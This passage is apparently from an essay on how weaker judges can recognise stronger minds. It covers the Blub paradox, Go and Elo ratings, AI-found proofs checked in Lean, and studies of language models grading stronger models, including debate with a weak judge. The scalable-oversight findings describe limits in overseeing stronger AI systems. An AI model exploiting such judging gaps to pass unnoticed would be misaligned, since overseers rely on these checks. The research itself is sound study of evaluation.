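Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" if it resembles the human kind and "strange" if it doesn't. They expect AI to be strange, with superhuman abilities alongside errors that few humans would make. They think the stranger an intelligence is, the more easily people will fail to appreciate what it is doing.

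One of their examples concerns programs that label images. Researchers can make these programs mislabel a picture by altering it so slightly that people see no difference. Experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs respond consistently to features of the images that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite this finding in reply to critics who have taken the errors as proof that the programs don't understand what they are labelling. Humans have blind spots too, such as optical illusions, and these would look ridiculous to anyone immune to them.

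A strange mind may be even easier to underrate than one that is simply greater. A Blub programmer looking at a stronger language at least finds every feature he relies on. Someone looking at a strange mind may find that it fails at something he does easily, and conclude that it is below him in general. But strangeness isn't evidence of superiority either. A program that labels a strawberry as a toy poodle is wrong, even if it is responding to something real in the image.

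The evidence for a single scale is better among humans. People who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the factor behind this *g*. In a debate that Aaronson, a computer scientist, describes on his blog, the psychologist Steven Pinker denied that superintelligence was a coherent concept. Aaronson thought it was, because he could imagine an AI doing things that would lead him to call it superintelligent, even though he couldn't define the term exactly. Sarah Constantin replied to Pinker that he had defended the statistical validity of *g*.

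Chilson and Schwitzgebel respond to arguments from test scores by saying that the correlations between scores and other abilities hold, at best, within one species. A language model can beat the average person on an IQ test but lack the other abilities that tend to accompany a high score in people.

Their argument doesn't rule out a mind that is better than humans at everything, because such a mind would rank higher however the abilities were weighted. When an acquaintance named the mathematician John Conway as more intelligent than Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky wondered whether Conway's brain was specialised in a different direction or better than his in every respect. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to keep different strengths and weaknesses from humans as long as it works differently from the human brain. If they are right, the Blub analogy is most useful when applied to one field at a time.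 An AI could be far better than every human at mathematics but worse than most at some everyday task, and people who saw it fail at that task might wrongly dismiss its mathematics too.

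## How a weaker judge can recognise a stronger mind

Someone who accepts the Blub paradox knows that a method he finds weird may be better than his own. He still doesn't know which weird methods are better, because bad methods look weird too.

Suppose a programmer meets 100 unfamiliar methods, of which 20 are better than his own, and all 100 look weird to him. Because they all look weird, a method's weirdness doesn't change its 20% chance of being better. Now suppose he has a test that 90% of the better methods pass, but only 10% of the others do. Then 18 better methods and 8 others pass, so a method that passes has an 18 in 26 chance of being better, or about 69%. Passing a second test of the same quality would raise this to about 95%, as long as the two tests' errors were unrelated.

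Weirdness would be evidence that a method is better if the better methods looked weird more often than the rest. If only half of the other 80 looked weird, 20 of the 60 weird methods would be better, and the chance would rise to 33%. But Graham describes only how stronger languages look to the Blub programmer, not how often useless features also look weird, so we can't infer even this modest increase from the parable.

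For the same reason, "you are a Blub programmer" doesn't prove a critic wrong. A Blub programmer will dismiss a language's extra features as clutter whether or not they are valuable, and when they are clutter he will be right. Users of two rival languages can also make the charge against each other with equal confidence. At most, a critic's ignorance is a reason to give his low opinion little weight, which puts the chance back at 20% and no higher. Calling him ignorant doesn't answer specific complaints, such as that a language has too few tested libraries. An enthusiast who wants to change the critic's mind has to show him something he can check.

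### Watching a strong player and losing to one

In an outcome test, the judge assesses a performer by checking the results and does not need to understand the method. Viaweb's customers used such a test when they chose its software without knowing what Lisp was. Board games are clearer examples because the players agree in advance on what counts as winning.

In *The Blub Paradox in Go* (2017), a forum discussion, Marcel Grünauer adapted Graham's parable to Go, a game in which two players place stones to surround territory. A player called Pio2001 thought the comparison worked for watching professionals, and admitted to being "blind to their true level" as a spectator. But Pio2001 had once, as a middling amateur, played a teaching game against a Korean professional without a handicap. Every move she made caused alarm, while other strong players had caused it only occasionally. Pio2001 defended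 a group of stones in the wrong way, then ran, found that this was also a mistake, and lost the whole left side of the board.

A weaker player watching a professional may see nothing wrong with either her move or the one he would have made. If he plays against her, he has to make his own move, and he finds out what is wrong with it when she replies.

Bill Spight, another player, objected that Pio2001 had known she was a professional. He doubted that she had played anything strange, and thought that, as a spectator, Pio2001 would have found most of her moves ordinary. He may be right about the alarm, but the left side was lost regardless of what Pio2001 felt. His remark also shows that a stronger mind need not look weird. A player called jeromie described giving a weaker opponent a three-stone head start and making up the difference with a few moves that probably seemed obvious afterwards.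 In jeromie's view, the analogy with programming fails because a Go player can see objectively that better moves than his own exist, even if he can't understand them.

### Why the highest levels blur

Losing to someone shows that he is stronger, but it is a poor measure of how much stronger. In the Elo system, which chess players use, a player's expected score per game is

```
1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))
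```

where d is his rating minus his opponent's. A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Suppose a club player faces one opponent rated 800 points above him and another rated 1,200 points above him. The first has an expected score of 0.990 against him and the second 0.999. In 100 games, he can expect about one point from the first and a tenth of a point from the second. If no games are drawn, he has about a 37% chance of losing all 100 to the weaker of the two.

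Yet the stronger opponent is rated 400 points above the weaker and has an expected score of 0.909 against him, or about nine wins in ten. The club player would learn more from a ten-game match between them than from his own hundred losses, and he would only need to know who won. So Yudkowsky's claim that levels far above one's own blur together may be true of a judge's impressions, and even of the results of his own games, but the judge can still tell the levels apart by having the stronger players play each other. In Go, he can also measure the gap between himself and a stronger player by the number of extra stones he needs to win half his games, which he couldn't learn from losing every game without a handicap.

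All this assumes that strength in the game lies on a single scale, which is a much safer assumption about chess than about intelligence in general.

### Tasks that are hard to do and easy to check

Outside games, a judge can look for tasks whose results are easier to check than to produce. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can check the answer 83 × 97 with one multiplication.

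An employer can use such a task to hire someone better than himself. Suppose his company's website takes eight seconds to load and nobody there knows why. He can pay each applicant for a day's work on a copy of the site, then use a stopwatch to time how long the copy takes to load. The task has to resemble the job, since a puzzle that is merely difficult may select people who are good at puzzles. Even a realistic task won't show whether someone will still be working hard in a year.

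Such a test can be strict. An employer with one vacancy, for example, can accept rejecting many excellent applicants to be more confident in the one it hires. Suppose that 20 of 100 applicants are excellent, and that the test passes 40% of them and 1% of the rest. It rejects 12 excellent applicants, but someone who passes has about a 91% chance of being excellent, compared with 69% for the gentler test above.

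In mathematics, finding a proof can be enormously harder than checking it. In *Sensitivity Conjecture resolved*, Aaronson estimated that finding Hao Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture was hundreds of thousands or millions of times harder than fully grasping it, counting everyone's search. Few proofs are so easy to check, and experts make mistakes. In 2019 Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a proof of another conjecture, posed by Aaronson and Andris Ambainis. They withdrew it after the mathematician Paata Ivanishvili found what looked like a fatal flaw in one of its lemmas, as Aaronson reports in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*.

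### A proof that its judge hadn't understood

In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced an AI proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture concerns how many times a computer must read from its input, a long string of 0s and 1s, to answer a yes-or-no question about it. Quantum computers sometimes need exponentially fewer reads than ordinary ones, but in the best-known cases the string has a hidden pattern. Aaronson and Ambainis wanted to know whether quantum computers could also have such an advantage on random strings.

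If a quantum computer reads the string T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the string's bits, with values between 0 and 1. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that if such a polynomial varies appreciably, at least one bit has a substantial influence on it, however long the string is. If they are right, an ordinary computer could read that bit, put its value into the polynomial, find the next influential bit, and continue until the polynomial hardly varied. For nearly all strings, it would learn the quantum computer's likely answer in a number of reads that grows as a fixed power of T.

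According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), its research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of the run. Lean, a program that checks every logical step, verified the proof. Four researchers who had proved a special case that August then read it and began writing a shorter explanation for experts. They told PSI that the proof brought several lines of earlier work together "in a rather magical way".

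In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he hadn't yet understood the proof of his own conjecture, but believed it because it had a Lean certificate and experts had gone through it and understood it. The certificate establishes that the conclusion follows, provided that somebody has checked that the formal statement matches the conjecture, which is much less work than following the proof. The experts could judge what the proof drew on and what others might learn from it, which a certificate doesn't show.

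The proof is strong evidence of ability in this field, since specialists had built research programmes around the problem. Aaronson thinks people would very likely have found a proof given some more years, so this one doesn't show an ability that no human could match. He also doesn't know how much PSI's own software contributed compared with the Anthropic model. Viaweb's success was similarly hard to attribute to one cause, because an outcome test measures everything that went into the result at once.

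Another proof from that autumn fits the parable more closely. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, on OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. Moshkovitz had worked toward a proof for years. OpenAI's proof used a recursive construction that she called "some alien craziness", and she still suspected that a more natural proof might exist. But a Lean certificate showed that the proof was correct. Some of the weirdness was just bad writing. She complained of irrelevant citations and of earlier results used without explanation of why they applied. A reader would have been equally wrong to take everything odd about the paper for depth or to dismiss it all.

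A checker matters even more when nobody can read the whole proof. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof Levent Alpöge obtained from Anthropic's models has 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Reading it at one line a second, 40 hours a week, would take more than two years.

### Judges without an answer key

Many questions have answers that can't be checked or settled by a contest. A judge who has to grade them anyway tends to rely on his own answers, as Dunning's subjects seemed to do. AI researchers can measure how much this reduces the accuracy of the grades, because they often use one language model to grade another that may be better.

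In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that such a judge can rank models in exactly the wrong order. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions and the judge gets 70 right. Model A gets the same 70 right and 10 more, and model B gets those 70 and 20 more. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same, so A also agrees with the judge on the 20 questions they both get wrong, and B on only 10. In total, A agrees with the judge on 90 questions and B on 80, although B got more right.

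| | Correct answers | Answers the judge marks as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 90 |
| Model B | 90 | 80 |
| A perfect model | 100 | 70 |

A model loses a point whenever it is right and the judge is wrong. The result assumes that the models are right wherever the judge is right, which is seldom exactly true, but real rankings are distorted too. When Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B, which answers 79% of questions correctly on a general-knowledge test called MMLU, to grade ten leading models on that test, the ranking was badly out of order.

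Researchers can correct for a judge's bias by obtaining the correct verdicts for a small sample of answers, measuring how far off the judge is, and adjusting the rest. Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, this method saves at most half of the correct verdicts researchers would need without a judge. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and the judge's verdicts are also right 90 times in 100. Even if the judge catches all 10 of the model's errors, it must also reject 10 correct answers, so half of its rejections are mistaken. By their formula, researchers would still need about 56% as many correct verdicts as they would without the judge. In their experiments with right-or-wrong grading, the saving exceeded half only when leading models judged a much weaker one. The limit doesn't apply where judging an answer is substantially easier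 than producing it.

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested AI judges on questions they couldn't answer. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 questions in mathematics and reasoning. Six language models produced 1,200 answers, which human experts marked. The judges then had to pick the correct one of two answers. The researchers scored the judges' agreement with the experts, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly itself and 0.30 on those it had got wrong. When it used its own answers as a reference, it scored 0.86 and 0.16. When given a correct human answer, it scored 0.83 even on the questions it had got wrong.

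So GPT-4o could recognise a right answer that it couldn't produce, but it needed somebody else to supply a correct answer key. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of 40 GPT-4 answers that an existing benchmark had used as its key were wrong or badly reasoned.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, worked out how good a judge can be if it solves each question itself and accepts only answers that match its own. Let c be its chance of solving the question and k the number of possible answers, and suppose that its mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong ones. Its chance of scoring a random correct answer above a random wrong one, with ties counted as half, is then

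```
1/2 + (ck − 1) / (2(k − 1))
```

With four options, a judge that solves 40% of the questions has a 60% chance of getting the order right. A judge that solves 25%, no better than guessing, has a 50% chance. Judges that share the graded model's mistakes do worse than the formula suggests. In the experiments, AI judges were usable on factual questions and graduate-level science but did no better than chance on research mathematics. Lean has been very useful in research mathematics, where a judge that learns nothing from reading the answers can still rely on a proof that passes the checker.

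Other evidence suggests that weaker judges can often recognise improvements they couldn't have made themselves. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), researchers had a model choose between answers written with and without user feedback. It preferred the better answer 87.7% of the time on questions where it could have made the improvement itself, and 72.2% where it couldn't. Direct comparison also helps. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), researchers used older models to predict how well newer ones would perform, and the predictions were more accurate when the judge compared answers in pairs than when it scored each alone.

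A critic can help further by turning a hard judgement into an easy check. For example, it might name an input on which a program fails, so that the judge can work through that one case. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model propose solutions to programming problems or visual puzzles and argue for them to a weaker judge. In one pairing, the proposer could solve 60.5% of the puzzles and the judge only 28.8%. In some runs, a second copy of the strong model acted as critic, saying whether it agreed and why. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings, on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked its objections instead of summarising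 them. Nearly all the improvement came from a single critique, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

### Advice, taste and long-range strategy

Elasky and colleagues chose tasks with known answers so they could check whether the judge was right, and they leave open whether a critic would help in less clear-cut fields. Advice is one such field, because a person who follows it rarely learns what would have happened otherwise. Even when he can score each recommendation as right or wrong, he needs about 150 yes-or-no decisions to tell an adviser who is right 60% of the time from a coin toss. That figure assumes he accepts a 5% risk of mistaking luck for skill and wants an 80% chance of noticing real skill. A company that makes one major decision a month would need almost 13 years to make that many.

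The usual substitute is expert opinion. *EuroExec* (2026) tested language models on open-ended decisions of the kind executives face and had human experts grade the answers. The researchers accept that another group of experts would give different scores, and that the study becomes harder to extend as the original experts move on. The grades are informative while the models are worse than the experts. A model with better judgement than the experts might lose marks wherever it disagreed with them, like the AI system in Manheim's cancer example.

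With taste, there may never be a result to check. Sales and prizes are outcomes, but they reflect the taste of buyers and juries, which the parable calls into question. The results of a long-range strategy may arrive after the people who chose it have retired, and by then those results will also reflect luck and later decisions. A cautious judge can ask the strategist for predictions that will come due within a year and check those, but someone can be good at one-year predictions and bad at planning for thirty years.
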